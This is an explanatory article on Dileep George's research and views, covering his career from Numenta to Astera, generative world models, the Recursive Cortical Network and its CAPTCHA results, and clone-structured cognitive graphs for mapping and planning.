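# Dileep George's public views on AGI, the brain and the limits of deep learning

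## Who Dileep George is and what he argues

Dileep George is an engineer and neuroscience researcher who has spent two decades trying to build thinking machines by working out how the brain thinks. He argues that general intelligence depends on an internal model of the world, which a person or machine can run forwards to imagine what would happen and backwards to infer the causes of what they see. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns such models from limited experience because evolution gave it good assumptions about how the world is structured. He expects engineers to need those assumptions too, and doubts that making today's neural networks larger will supply them.

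### From Numenta to Astera

George states two goals on his website, to understand how the brain works and to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and his career has alternated between them. He studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay and then at Stanford. In 2005, while a doctoral student, he founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky and Jeff Hawkins, the designer of the PalmPilot handheld computer. He and Hawkins developed hierarchical temporal memory, a theory of how the neocortex (the layered part of the cortex that mammals have) learns and reasons.

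The theory describes a stack of similar units. Each unit learns which patterns tend to follow one another in time, sends a summary to the unit above and receives predictions back. For example, when a dog turns its head, the eye receives several quite different images within a second. A unit that groups images by their closeness in time learns to treat them all as one dog, without needing labels. George has since changed the mathematics several times, but his later work keeps the hierarchy, downward prediction and learning from sequences.

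George left Numenta in 2010 to found Vicarious with the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix. In the Modern CTO Podcast's *Dileep George*, he recalled that its team of six did only research for the first few years. The company then turned to robots, partly because better algorithms would open up more uses for them, and partly because George thinks intelligence requires interaction with the physical world, which a text-only system lacks. Its first product was a robot arm that picks objects out of a cluttered bin and packs them. George pointed out that a five-year-old can do this, but it was hard for machines. Vicarious also produced the two pieces of research he relies on most: the Recursive Cortical Network, a vision model that read the distorted letters of CAPTCHA puzzles after seeing few examples, and the clone-structured cognitive graph, a model of how the hippocampus turns a sequence of observations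 into a map.

Alphabet bought Vicarious in 2022. The robotics business went to Intrinsic, another Alphabet company, and the research team, including George, went to DeepMind. He stayed until February 2026, when he became Head of AI at the Astera Institute, a research organisation that the software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb founded. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) promised the effort over $1 billion over the next decade. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, who came with George from DeepMind, leads the research on models for long-range planning. They work alongside the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, whose division studies how the brain builds perceptions. Astera's *Leadership* page now lists George as Head of AI Research.

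The reasoning in that announcement is McCaleb's and is milder than George's. McCaleb granted that scaling transformers, the neural network design behind today's large language models, had produced remarkable results and would probably continue to. He objected that money and effort were concentrated on one approach while others went unexplored. Current systems, he wrote, could not keep a long plan coherent, learn continuously from experience, learn from a handful of examples or reliably handle situations unlike their training data. He also thought that brain-like designs would be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive", but offered no experiment to support this. A funder could accept all of this and still expect scaling to work, since funding several approaches is reasonable either way, whereas George is making a stronger claim about what intelligence requires.

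### The vocabulary of the argument

In an August 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, George used the example of a burglar alarm to explain his picture of the mind. Either a burglar or an earthquake can set the alarm off. Someone at the office learns that their alarm at home is ringing and drives back, fearing a burglary. On the way, they hear on the car radio about a nearby earthquake and worry less.

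The burglar and the earthquake are latent variables, which the driver never observes and has to infer. The driver's knowledge of how each one triggers the alarm is a generative model, meaning a model of how hidden causes produce data. If *z* stands for the hidden causes and *x* for the observation, the model consists of *p(z)*, the probability of each cause before any evidence arrives, and *p(x|z)*, the probability of the observation given that cause. The driver can run the model forwards, by picking a cause and imagining its effects, or backwards, by applying Bayes' rule. Under this rule, *p(z|x)*, the probability of a cause given the observation, is proportional to *p(x|z)* × *p(z)*.

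As an invented example, suppose that burglaries and earthquakes each happen on one day in a thousand, independently, and that either one always sets off the alarm and nothing else does. When the alarm rings, the probability of a burglary is 0.001 / (1 − 0.999²), or about one half. The radio report of an earthquake lowers it to one in a thousand, its level before the alarm rang, because the earthquake alone explains the alarm. Statisticians call this "explaining away", and George thinks that circuits linking the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, do something similar when two interpretations could each explain the same sight. He told Fridman that much of this account was still hypothesis.

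A discriminative model maps an input straight to an answer without modeling the causes. An email filter trained on messages people marked as spam can work this way, classifying each email by its words with no account of who writes spam or why. A discriminative alarm-checker trained on years of records would learn that about half of all alarms meant burglars, but news of an earthquake would help it only if its makers had included radio reports among the inputs. Generative models appeal to George in large part because he wants one model that can answer many questions, including ones nobody planned for. However, someone has to specify the causal structure or find a way of learning it, and running a rich generative model backwards usually takes many rounds of computation, while a discriminative model needs a single pass.

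Every learner needs an inductive bias, a set of built-in assumptions that make it prefer some explanations of the data over others. George's example is that people can tell cats from dogs at a glance but are very bad at reading QR codes, which computers read easily. Human vision has built-in assumptions suited to natural scenes, where surfaces and outlines tend to be continuous, and QR codes violate them. An engineer has to decide how many such assumptions to build into a machine and how many it can learn from data.

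A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to one's own actions. George asked Fridman to think of the bottle on the table, then its cap, then what would happen if something hit the bottle, which a person can predict without hitting it.

George argues against an approach that combines end-to-end deep learning with scaling. End-to-end deep learning means training one many-layered neural network from raw input to final output by adjusting all its weights together. A dictation app, for example, can learn this way to turn sound into text without anyone programming in the rules of phonetics. Scaling means improving such a network by making it larger and giving it more data and computing power. The word suggestions on an old phone and a chatbot's answers both come from predicting likely next words, and much of the difference between them is size.

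### What he means by AGI and by "brain-inspired"

George told the Modern CTO Podcast that Vicarious's mission was to build AGI, by which he meant "machines that are intelligent like us". Such machines would build rich models of the world, use them in new situations, and have the common sense to know how to behave there.

Many definitions of AGI mention only results, such as the share of human work that a system can do, but George's also specifies how the system must achieve them. A machine that did every office job in some other way would meet a results-only definition but not his, so part of his thesis is true by definition. Evidence can settle the other part, which is whether a machine without an explicit, structured world model can deal with really new situations.

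He ranks minds on the same principle. A mosquito gets by on responses that evolution has tuned to its niche, a horse has a much richer model of its surroundings, and people also model other minds, including their beliefs about the world. The name Vicarious reflects George's view that the highest form of intelligence is seeing the world from someone else's position. It also echoes "vicarious trial and error," the psychologists' term for an animal weighing an action without performing it. He credits the neocortex with the jump from reptiles to mammals. This is a simplification, since crows make tools without a layered neocortex, which suggests that evolution has found more than one brain architecture that supports intelligence.

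George uses "brain-inspired" in a narrower sense than the term might suggest. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had no faith in simulating a brain neuron by neuron, as Henry Markram's Blue Brain project set out to do. Markram's team built detailed electrical models of single neurons, connected them according to statistics from experiments, and planned to run the simulation to see what happened. George called the neuron models sophisticated and roughly correct, but argued that an engineer who had a perfect model of a transistor and wired up millions of them partly by guesswork would be very unlikely to end up with a working microprocessor. The engineer would first need Boolean logic, then an understanding of how gates carry it out, and only then transistors. In his view, people who build a simulation without a theory have no way to debug it when it misbehaves and can only add detail.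 He was not much impressed by apparent successes either, because large groups of simulated neurons oscillate anyway, and researchers can adjust the settings until the rhythm resembles one from a real brain.

Fridman brought up a well-known paper in which the methods of neuroscience failed to reveal how a microprocessor worked. George thought the paper's lesson was overstated, because an electrical engineer restricted to those methods would have failed too. In his view, neuroscientists find useful things, and somebody then has to fit the findings into a computational account. He starts from a finding, for instance that more connections in the visual cortex run back towards the eye than away from it, and asks what computation this could serve. He answers that the brain projects its expectations onto sensory input. He then builds a model that has to perform the whole task, such as recognising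 objects. Getting it to work fills gaps that the biology left open, and the finished model suggests what a given layer of cortex might be doing, which experimenters can check.

Deciding which features of the cortex matter takes a great deal of judgement, because it has countless features, most of them perhaps accidents of biology, and a model that works may do so for reasons unrelated to the brain. George raised a version of this problem on Bluesky in March 2025, when he asked, half in jest, how neuroscientists could be sure that the brain was not simply a large transformer. One replied that the brain often uses top-down attention, which most transformers lack. George welcomed this as a hypothesis and asked for others. He also dismissed the argument that rival designs lose only because today's chips suit transformers. Given an algorithm worth scaling and enough money, he wrote, building the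 hardware was "purely an engineering problem".

### His outlook, and where to find his views

At a conclave in Kochi in October 2023, George said that people "should be very optimistic about AI" and predicted that it would affect radiology, insurance and customer service within four or five years (Onmanorama, 2023). He estimated that software that functions and makes decisions like a human brain would take ten to twenty years. He expected AI to help replace the jobs it removed by teaching people new ones, alongside social safety measures, and he supported "some amount of regulations". He thought people would not value art that a machine produced automatically, because it would lack a human connection.

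The forecast deserves the caution that George had urged three years earlier. He told Fridman that a *New York Times* article had put human flight a century away three years before the Wright brothers flew. The article actually came out in October 1903, about ten weeks before the flight, and its estimate was a million years or more, so his errors weakened his own point.

His statements are scattered, and they are useful for different things.

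- Brain Inspired's *BI 013 Dileep George* (2018) dates from the robotics years at Vicarious. Brain Inspired's *BI 087 Dileep George* (2020) is the one to hear on the hippocampus and cognitive maps, and it also takes up whether brain-inspired AI is over-hyped.
- The Lex Fridman Podcast episode runs to more than two hours and has the fullest account of what he takes from the brain, with shorter passages on GPT-3 and consciousness. The machine-made transcript has "captures" for CAPTCHAs, so it is safer for the argument than for exact wording.
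- TWIML AI's *Common Sense as an Algorithmic Framework with Dileep George* (2020) deals with common sense and with what "language understanding" involves, and its notes link to the underlying papers.
- The Modern CTO Podcast is the source for his definition of AGI and his reasons for choosing robots.
- The Trajectory's *Dileep George* (2024) concerns the long-run future. He wants strong AI to remain a tool and not become humanity's successor.
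- A question-and-answer piece from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, has a short explanation in his own words of how an animal with no sense of location could learn a map.
- His blog holds the essays, among them *Welcome to the exciting dirigibles era of AI* (2023), which compares large language models to airships, and a later post on the risks of not building AGI. On 7 November 2025 George announced *AI consciousness, qualia, and personhood*, a set of questions and answers giving his current positions on whether AIs can be conscious and whether people should regard them as persons. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.)
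- AGI Comics, his cartoon series, makes fun of the field. He built its website entirely by having an AI write the code, and reported that the process felt "magical" at times, provided one would settle for "good enough".

McCaleb's announcement is still the main public document on George's work at Astera. It is reliable on money and staff but only indirect evidence of what George thinks. His remarks at a Simons Institute workshop on language models, which he reposted from a listener's notes, are more direct. Asked whether such models understand, he answered, "They understand in a way that's very different from how humans understand." He also said that language is a mechanism for controlling other people's mental simulations. On that view, a sentence about a bottle falling off a table works because the listener already has a model in which bottles fall.

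## Why he thinks perception needs a generative model shaped by the cortex

*From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) gives the fullest version of George's case for copying the cortex. The argument begins with a theorem about learning and ends with advice to engineers.

1. No learning method does well on every possible problem, so a fast learner must carry assumptions that suit the problems it meets.
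2. People learn from few examples, so the brain must carry assumptions that suit the world.
3. The anatomy of the cortex and the illusions people see are clues to those assumptions.
4. Engineers should therefore work out what the assumptions are and build them into machines.

### Why a learner needs assumptions

The first step rests on the "no free lunch" theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready. Suppose there are four pictures, each of which may or may not contain a cat, and a learner is given the answer for three of them. If every way of labelling the four is equally likely, the last picture is as likely to contain a cat as not, whatever the other three contain, so no rule for guessing can beat a coin toss. A learner can do better only if some labellings are more likely than others, for instance because similar pictures tend to share a label, and that is an assumption about the world.

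Stronger assumptions make learning faster but suit fewer problems. George and his co-authors want a "Goldilocks" set of assumptions, specific enough for quick learning and general enough to cover what people do well. They take the brain as proof that such a set exists.

The theorem doesn't determine which assumptions to choose, and ordinary neural networks already have some. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) reports that they strongly favour simple functions. The probability that a network starts out with a given function *f* falls roughly as 2^(−*K(f)*), where *K(f)* is the length of the shortest description of *f*. Each extra bit of description halves the probability, which offsets the doubling in the number of possible functions. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg and the statistician Peter Grünwald reject the popular reading of the theorem, that all learning algorithms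 are equivalent. They prefer to judge an algorithm relative to the model its user supplies, as *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* recounts. So George needs evidence that the brain's assumptions work better than a general preference for simplicity.

He often cites children, and told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a five-year-old who has just learned the alphabet can read a new style of CAPTCHA without practising on it. But that child has spent five years looking at things and inherited a visual system that evolution shaped over far longer, so a comparison with a network trained from scratch exaggerates the difference. People can also recognise things unlike any they have seen, such as a rainbow-coloured banana or a chair made of ice, which is better evidence. George and colleagues add that children recognise line drawings without training,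 though the 1962 study they cite followed only one child.

To find the assumptions, they look for features of the brain that match both a regularity in the world and a computational advantage, a method they call triangulation. In V1, the first area of the visual cortex, columns of cells called blobs respond to patches of surface, while the interblobs between them respond mainly to edges at particular angles. This division matches the way surfaces in the world tend to vary smoothly and then change abruptly at an outline. Storing shape and surface separately can also reduce how much a learner has to learn. With ten shapes and ten textures, it has twenty things to learn, instead of a hundred if it stores every combination.

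George does not want to copy everything about the cortex. Convolutional neural networks, a standard deep-learning design for images, apply the same feature detectors at every position in a picture, which the visual cortex does not do, partly because the eye sees the centre of its view very differently from the edges. George called convolution a very good engineering trick, but he expects it to disappear once robots have moving eyes and heads.

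### What the Kanizsa triangle suggests about feedback

The Kanizsa triangle consists of three black discs, each with a wedge missing. The wedges face one another and mark the corners of a triangle. People see faint edges between the discs, where the page is blank.

George told Fridman that neurons in the visual cortex also respond to these illusory edges, but later than to real ones, and he attributed the delay to feedback. George and Hawkins's *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* (2009) gives timings from recordings by Tai Sing Lee and My Nguyen. Responses to the illusory edges appeared in the upper layers of V1 about 100 milliseconds after the figure appeared, and in the deep layers after 120 to 190 milliseconds. In V2, the next stage up, they appeared at about 70 milliseconds. That order is consistent with V2 detecting the triangle and sending feedback to V1, but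 sideways connections within V1 could also help to carry an edge across a gap. George's own model uses both feedback and sideways connections.

He thinks all vision works this way, with expectations and input combining into the best overall explanation. Applied to images, Bayes' rule reads:

P(cause | image) ∝ P(image | cause) × P(cause)

A white triangle lying on top of three whole discs would produce exactly this picture. Three separate notched discs could produce it only if they happened to line up. We therefore see a triangle, including the edges that are missing from the picture.

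### How one letter explains away another

Designers of text CAPTCHAs crowd letters together because an "r" touching an "n" looks like an "m". A program that examines one patch at a time will find strong evidence for the wrong letter.

*A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the remedy with a network of three features and three pixels. The example below uses the same network, with letters as features, strokes as pixels and invented numbers. An image contains three upright strokes in a row. An "m" produces all three, an "r" the left and middle ones (its arm runs into the next letter), and an "n" the middle and right ones. Each letter has a one-in-ten chance of being present, independently of the others, and a stroke appears whenever at least one letter produces it.

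Five combinations of letters could produce all three strokes. A second clue is a small gap in the ink near the top. An "r" followed by an "n" always leaves this gap, but an "m" has it only one time in a hundred, because of a printing fault.

| Letters present | Probability before looking | After seeing the strokes | After seeing the gap as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| m alone | 0.081 | 74% | 8% |
| m and r | 0.009 | 8% | 1% |
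| m and n | 0.009 | 8% | 1% |
| m, r and n | 0.001 | 1% | 0.1% |
| r and n | 0.009 | 8% | 90% |

Given only the strokes, the probability that an "m" is present is 92%. If someone then confirmed that there was an "r" and an "n", it would fall back to its initial 10%, because those two letters explain every stroke without an "m". Even without that confirmation, the gap has a similar effect because it makes "r and n" the best explanation of the whole image.

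With a full alphabet and many possible positions, there are too many combinations for any program to list. George's model instead uses belief propagation, in which each part of the network repeatedly exchanges messages with the parts connected to it. On the first pass upwards, every letter gets full credit for the strokes it could explain. The letters then send messages back down, and on the next pass the strongest candidates get most of the credit. This continues until the network settles. Because the connections form loops, the network is not guaranteed to settle on the right answer, and two nearly equal readings can each be stable.

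A neural network trained on enough crowded letters can learn to give the same answers in a single pass. George calls this amortized inference, because the work happens during training. He told Fridman that it can look like reasoning on the fly but depends on earlier training on such combinations. In Ideastream's *AI model fundamentally cracks CAPTCHAs, scientists say* (2017), he gave the example of a deep network that learns A and B and then struggles when the two overlap.

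### How the Recursive Cortical Network reads an image

The Recursive Cortical Network (RCN) applies these ideas to whole images, with one model for surfaces and another for shapes. The surface model is a grid of patches, each of which should resemble its neighbours in colour or texture unless an outline runs between them. Because the network stores the outline of an A separately from its surface, it can recognise a striped A without having seen one.

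The shape model is a hierarchy that alternates features with pools. A feature is a set of parts that belong together. In one example from George and colleagues, short line segments make up a corner, and four corners make up a square. A pool is a set of alternatives, such as the same corner in several slightly different positions. The network selects one of them, which lets it tolerate distortion. Convolutional networks also alternate detection with pooling, and George told Fridman that RCN resembles them if one looks only at the upward path.

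With pools alone, every corner of a square could move independently, so the sides would no longer meet and the generated shapes would be jagged. RCN therefore has lateral connections between neighbouring pools, which favour choices that keep a contour continuous. It also keeps a separate copy of a feature for each larger shape that contains it, so the same short curve can have one set of neighbours in an O and another in an S.

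RCN reads an image by first making a fast forward pass that proposes likely letters. A backward pass then takes the strongest proposals, works out where their contours should be and compares these with the image. This process rejects accidental letters, such as a "v" formed by the strokes of two neighbouring letters. The output is the letters, the pixels that belong to each, and any hidden parts the model filled in. George said in The World's *CAPTCHAs are supposed to separate humans from robots online* (2017) that the system tries to explain all the pixels of a new image "in terms of the characters it has seen before".

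People designed much of RCN by hand, including the split between shape and surface, the alternating layers, the use of only positive weights, and the order in which messages travel. RCN learns its contour features, its lateral connections and the settings of its surface model from data, without the backpropagation that trains deep networks. When Fridman asked how far the design was hard-coded for CAPTCHAs, George replied that it was "not really hardcoded" because the same assumptions hold for natural scenes in general.

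### The CAPTCHA results

The team published RCN in *Science* in 2017. The paper's title described it as a vision model that learns from little data and can defeat text CAPTCHAs. George told Fridman that deep-learning benchmarks typically have training sets a hundred or a thousand times larger than their test sets, and that he wanted to reverse that ratio.

Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017), a companion post, gives the success rates of a single model on four types of CAPTCHA:

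| CAPTCHA type | RCN success rate |
|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA (Google) | 66.6% |
| BotDetect | 64.4% |
| Yahoo | 57.4% |
| PayPal | 57.1% |

Security researchers regard a CAPTCHA as broken once a program solves 1% of them. People solve 87.4% of reCAPTCHAs, according to Inside Science's *Robots Break Popular 'I Am Not a Robot' Tests* (2017), so RCN easily broke the test but still solved far fewer than people do. Versions of RCN tuned to one CAPTCHA style solved up to 90%.

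To compare RCN with deep learning, Vicarious trained a convolutional network on CAPTCHAs and then moved the letters slightly further apart. The network performed poorly, while RCN remained accurate. On a benchmark of text in photographed scenes, RCN needed about 300 times less training data than competing deep-learning models. George recalled that RCN reached 95% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after training on tens or hundreds of examples rather than the usual 60,000. When he and his colleagues added kinds of noise absent from the training data, the convolutional network's performance fell significantly more than RCN's.

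These are real advantages in learning from little data, but the spacing test is less decisive because its makers could easily have generated images with varied spacings to train the convolutional network. *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) describes this approach, with networks trained on the output of a program that generated CAPTCHAs in a given style. The networks were fast and very accurate, but brittle when the test images differed from what the program produced. Improving the program made them more robust. This partly supports George, since the quality of the generative model still determined the result. Yet the networks used that model only in training and needed no top-down pass when reading, which undercuts his claim that perception requires one.

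### LeCun's criticism and George's answers

The dispute over RCN started four years before the paper. In an October 2013 release headed "Vicarious AI Passes First Turing Test", Vicarious (2013) announced success rates of up to 90% on CAPTCHAs from Google, Yahoo, PayPal and others, but it published no method. Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI* quoted several sceptics, including Luis von Ahn, a co-inventor of the CAPTCHA, who had already received as many as 50 claims to have beaten it. George said that writing papers was "very constraining" because it made researchers think a year ahead, and called CAPTCHAs a "stepping stone" to a general algorithm for vision.

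Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, called the announcement "a textbook example of AI hype of the worst kind". A Numenta mailing-list thread, *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA 'Turing test'* (2013), preserves his post and George's reply. LeCun argued that:

- only spammers and security researchers cared about breaking CAPTCHAs;
- anyone could claim success on a dataset of their own making;
- recognising objects in photographs was much harder, and deep learning already did it decently;
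- a system of his from twenty years earlier could separate and read strings of characters.

George answered that CAPTCHAs contain many of the problems that make vision hard in general. He said the 90% figure came from 10,000 images downloaded from reCAPTCHA, and posted a link to them. He wrote that his system also recognised objects, and that the letters in LeCun's video were already well separated. He also promised results on standard benchmarks.

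The 2017 publication answered much of this criticism. Vicarious released reference code and named its datasets. The convolutional network in its spacing test followed a Google design for reading house numbers in Street View, the kind of system LeCun had described as far more impressive. However, the single general model scored between 57% and 67%. The 90% figure applied to models tuned for one style, a distinction missing from the 2013 headline figure.

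LeCun's point about photographs still holds. He had named ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the right test, but George chose not to compete on it because, he told Fridman, such benchmarks suit algorithms with huge training sets. George and colleagues show RCN parsing one real-world image, and Vicarious used the model to help robots pick and track objects, so it did work beyond text. But letters are nearly all outline, which suits a model built around contours. Fur, foliage and shadows make outlines much harder to find in natural scenes, and neither example measures how well RCN handles a variety of them.

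Gizmodo's *Tech company claims "major breakthrough" in developing AI* quotes a *Science* reporter who sent the company three CAPTCHAs in 2013. The system solved one from PayPal at once but failed on the other two. One of these used Cyrillic letters, which it had never learned. The other had a chessboard pattern of black and white patches, which put sharp edges all over the image and broke the assumption that surfaces are smooth. In Popular Science's *Software Learns To Crack CAPTCHAs*, the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith questioned the company's claim to learn letters from ten examples, asking whether ten were enough for any font or whether each new font needed more.

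George was modest about how far RCN had got. In 2020 he told Fridman that CAPTCHAs were not solved "in the way that humans solve it", and that no system, whatever its training data, could read an entirely new style. He said this before general-purpose AI models that accept images came into wide use, so it is weak evidence about the systems of 2026. A fair test today would use a style invented after a model's training had ended, since ordinary text CAPTCHAs have been on the web for decades. Even a perfect score would not address George's other complaint, which was about how much data models need.

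LeCun has since moved closer to George on one point. In a 2026 interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he said he hoped that a system trained to predict video would learn how the world works, including that it has three dimensions and that objects move independently, but that this had proved much harder with video than with text. Both men want machines with an internal model of the world. LeCun hopes machines will learn its structure through prediction, while George would build more of it in from the start. George and colleagues concede that learning complex graphical models, a family that includes RCN, "remains a significant challenge", and they expect AGI to combine them with neural networks.

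### The charge of hype, and the later work on cortical circuits

Fridman suggested to George that brain-inspired AI attracts big claims and deserves some scepticism. George replied that *Science* was a hard journal to get into and that he stood by the paper's main ideas, especially feedback, lateral connections and treating recognition and segmentation as one problem. "I don't treat brain inspired as a marketing term," he said. He thought much of the scepticism was a bandwagon effect. As evidence, he recalled that the paper had presented RCN as an alternative to deep learning, but the journal's press office had announced it as a new deep learning model that solves CAPTCHAs.

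The anecdote is a fair criticism of the press office, but publication in a good journal does not show that RCN worked because it resembles the brain. To show that, someone would have to remove the brain-derived parts one at a time and measure how much performance drops, then check whether real brains have the circuits the model requires. George takes up the second task in his later work.

George wrote the 2025 paper at Google DeepMind. In it, he and his colleagues examine how neurons could carry out RCN's message-passing. They treat each column of cortex as a yes-or-no variable, such as "there is a vertical edge here" or "there is a letter B". In their model, layer 4 of the column adds up the evidence arriving from below, layers 2 and 3 handle contour continuity and pooling, layer 5 combines the result with expectations from above, and layer 6 sends predictions down to the previous stage.

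George and his co-authors place explaining away in the thalamus, between successive cortical stages. This would account for the puzzling fact that cortical areas are connected both directly and indirectly through the thalamus. The direct route could deliver a fast first guess, and the slower one could use expectations and attention to choose between explanations.

The model also reproduces the illusory edges of Kanizsa figures, including the delay before they appear. It offers an explanation for why people recognise a partly covered object more easily than one with the same parts erased. The model treats an erased part as evidence against the object, but a covered part as unknown.

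Agreement with known anatomy is weak support for the circuit, because George used that anatomy to design RCN. New predictions are a better test, and the paper includes some, such as which layers should fall quiet when a person attends to an object and ignores its background. George and his co-authors call the circuit a starting point and accept that neurons could implement the same computation in several ways. It covers only the ventral pathway, the part of the visual system that recognises objects, and does not yet use motion or depth.

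## Structured world models, planning and the claim that they are easier to control

RCN can find a bottle in a picture, but a robot needs more than recognition to judge whether the bottle is safe at the edge of a table. George thinks an intelligent agent has to simulate different actions and compare their outcomes before it acts.

Many researchers agree that machines need a world model. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that LeCun, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, all consider one essential. George's more distinctive claim is that the model should have explicit parts, such as objects, causes and places, that a planner can search and a person can inspect.

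### Common sense and language as simulation

George thinks common sense and language both rest on simulation. If you hear that a friend ran upstairs with a full cup of coffee, you will probably suspect a stained carpet, though nobody mentioned a spill or a carpet. On George's account, the words trigger a simulation in your head that supplies those details.

"Language understanding" is therefore a set of connected abilities, many of which work without words. You would have drawn the same conclusion if you had seen your friend on the stairs. A system trained only on text might also predict the stain, because people often write about spilled coffee, so you can't tell from a correct answer whether it simulated anything. Unusual variations, such as a cup of frozen coffee, are a better test because the system is less likely to have read the answer.

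### Learning the rules of Breakout

Vicarious tested planning by simulation on Breakout, a video game in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) described a program that learned the game's causes and effects as a set of small rules, or schemas. One schema might be that a brick disappears when the ball hits it. Several schemas can predict the same event, which lets the program consider alternative causes. To plan, it picks a reward it could reach and works backwards through the schemas to find the actions that lead to it.

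The team then changed the game and gave the program no further training. They compared it with A3C, a deep reinforcement-learning method that learns by trial and error which actions tend to score well. These are the average scores when both systems received information about the objects on the screen:

| Change to the game | Schema Network | A3C |
|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 41.4 | 11.1 |
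| Wall in the middle of the screen | 35.2 | 8.0 |
| One group of bricks that reappears in random places | 21.4 | 6.9 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −0.1 | −17.5 |

The comparison favored A3C, which trained on twice as many frames and was scored on only the best two of its five runs. However, the researchers gave both systems labels showing which pixels belonged to the ball, the paddle, the walls and the bricks, so Schema Networks did not have to discover objects. The game was also fully predictable, and the learning method could not handle contradictory examples. Kansky and colleagues acknowledged most of these simplifications. A3C learns no model of the game, so the result is good evidence for learning a model, but weaker evidence that the model has to consist of explicit rules.

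### How clones turn a sequence into a map

Unlike a Breakout player, who sees the whole board, an animal in a maze sees only its immediate surroundings, and two corridors can look exactly alike. In *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (2021), George, Rikhye and colleagues proposed the clone-structured cognitive graph (CSCG) as an account of how the hippocampus deals with this. The model has several hidden copies, or clones, of each observation. All the clones of "grey corridor" match the same sight, but each can represent a different place or a different route to it.

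Suppose an animal experiences the sequences A-B-C and D-B-E equally often. At B, a model that uses only the current observation gives C and E a 50% probability each. If the model instead has two clones of B, with A leading to B₁ and then C, and D leading to B₂ and then E, it predicts the next observation after B correctly every time.

The CSCG calculates the probability of a sequence of observations *x* and actions *a* as follows:

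P(x, a) = Σ P(z₁) ∏ P(zₙ₊₁, aₙ | zₙ)

Here *zₙ* is the clone at step *n*. *P(z₁)* is the probability of starting at a given clone, and each later term is the probability of taking action *aₙ* and arriving at the next clone. Multiplying these terms gives the probability of one route through the clones, and the sum adds the probabilities of all routes that match the observations.

The example has no actions, so the calculation leaves them out. For A-B-C, the route through B₁ contributes ½ × 1 × 1 and the route through B₂ contributes zero, so the probability is ½. For A-B-E, both routes contribute zero. A model without clones would give each sequence a probability of ¼, even though A-B-E never happened.

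The CSCG learns which clone to use without labels. It starts with slightly random connections and improves them by expectation maximization, which alternates between estimating which clone was active at each moment, using what came before and after, and adjusting the connections to fit those estimates.

Suppose A initially leads to B₁ 60% of the time and D leads to B₂ 60% of the time, while both clones lead equally often to C and E. In the first round, the model assigns the B in A-B-C to B₁ with 60% confidence. It therefore strengthens the link from B₁ to C, which raises its confidence to 69% in the second round, 84% in the third and 96% in the fourth. The difference keeps growing until each clone has its own context.

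In one experiment, a simulated agent wandered around a room with 48 locations but only four colours. After 50,000 steps, the CSCG had recovered the room's layout without any built-in notion of two-dimensional space. In another, the agent explored two overlapping rooms separately. The model joined them at the shared corner and distinguished that corner from an identical-looking patch elsewhere in the first room.

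Empty rooms were harder to map because only the walls provided clues. The model mapped a room of 6 by 8 squares perfectly but confused a few central squares in one of 9 by 11. It also needed about a thousand steps per location to learn the coloured room, far more than a few examples, although having four colours made the task unusually ambiguous.

The model also reproduces some odd findings from rats. When a rat alternates between left and right turns in a maze, some hippocampal neurons fire in the shared corridor only before a left turn, and others only before a right. The CSCG likewise learns separate clones of the corridor for left and right turns. In a task with a reward after four laps of a track, it learned a different clone for each lap, much as different neurons in rats appear to fire on different laps. One mechanism accounts for all these results, but they were known before George's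 team built the model, and rival theories of the hippocampus also explain some of them.

### Planning on the map

To plan a route, the user specifies the agent's current clone and a goal. The program spreads a signal outwards from that clone, one action at a time, until it reaches the goal, then traces the route back to find the actions. Because the goal is not part of the map, the user can choose a new one without retraining. George and colleagues contrast this with a popular theory in which the brain stores predictions that depend on its present habits and has to recalculate them when its goals change.

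A CSCG can also reuse its map in a new place. The researchers trained one on a room, then moved the agent to another room with the same layout but different sights. They kept the connections between clones and relearned only which sight went with each clone. After 20 steps along the edge of the new room, the agent could find the shortest way back to its starting point through squares it had never visited. When an obstacle blocked a planned move, it planned again from where it stood. Visiting every location at least once was enough for it to learn the whole room. The CSCG is slow to learn its first map but quick to reuse it, which supports George's view that people learn fast because they already have suitable structure.

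Searching a large map step by step takes a lot of computation. In a maze of 16 rooms arranged in four groups, a standard algorithm for finding clusters in networks recovered the groups from the learned graph. The program could then plan a route first between groups, then between rooms, and finally between squares.

### How a language model might learn from a prompt

Large language models can pick up a task from an example in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues, 2023), which George co-wrote, showed that a CSCG can do this too, using words instead of places.

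As with rooms, the model gives a word different clones when its contexts need to be kept separate. "Bank" in "river bank" gets a different clone from "bank" in "bank robber". The model can also merge contexts. After training on "bread and butter" and "milk and honey", it may use the same clone of "and" for both phrases, and so accept "bread and honey".

The model also learned 13 operations on lists and grids, such as reversing a list, and was tested with symbols it had never seen. Suppose the prompt shows the list K T R turning into R T K. The brackets around the lists narrow the operation to three possibilities: reversing the list, moving the last item to the front, or moving the first item to the end. The model tries to fit the new symbols into the slots of all three. Moving the last item to the front would give R K T, and moving the first to the end would give T R K, so only reversal fits.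 The model can then reverse another list. This is called rebinding, because the learned pattern stays the same while its slots take new contents.

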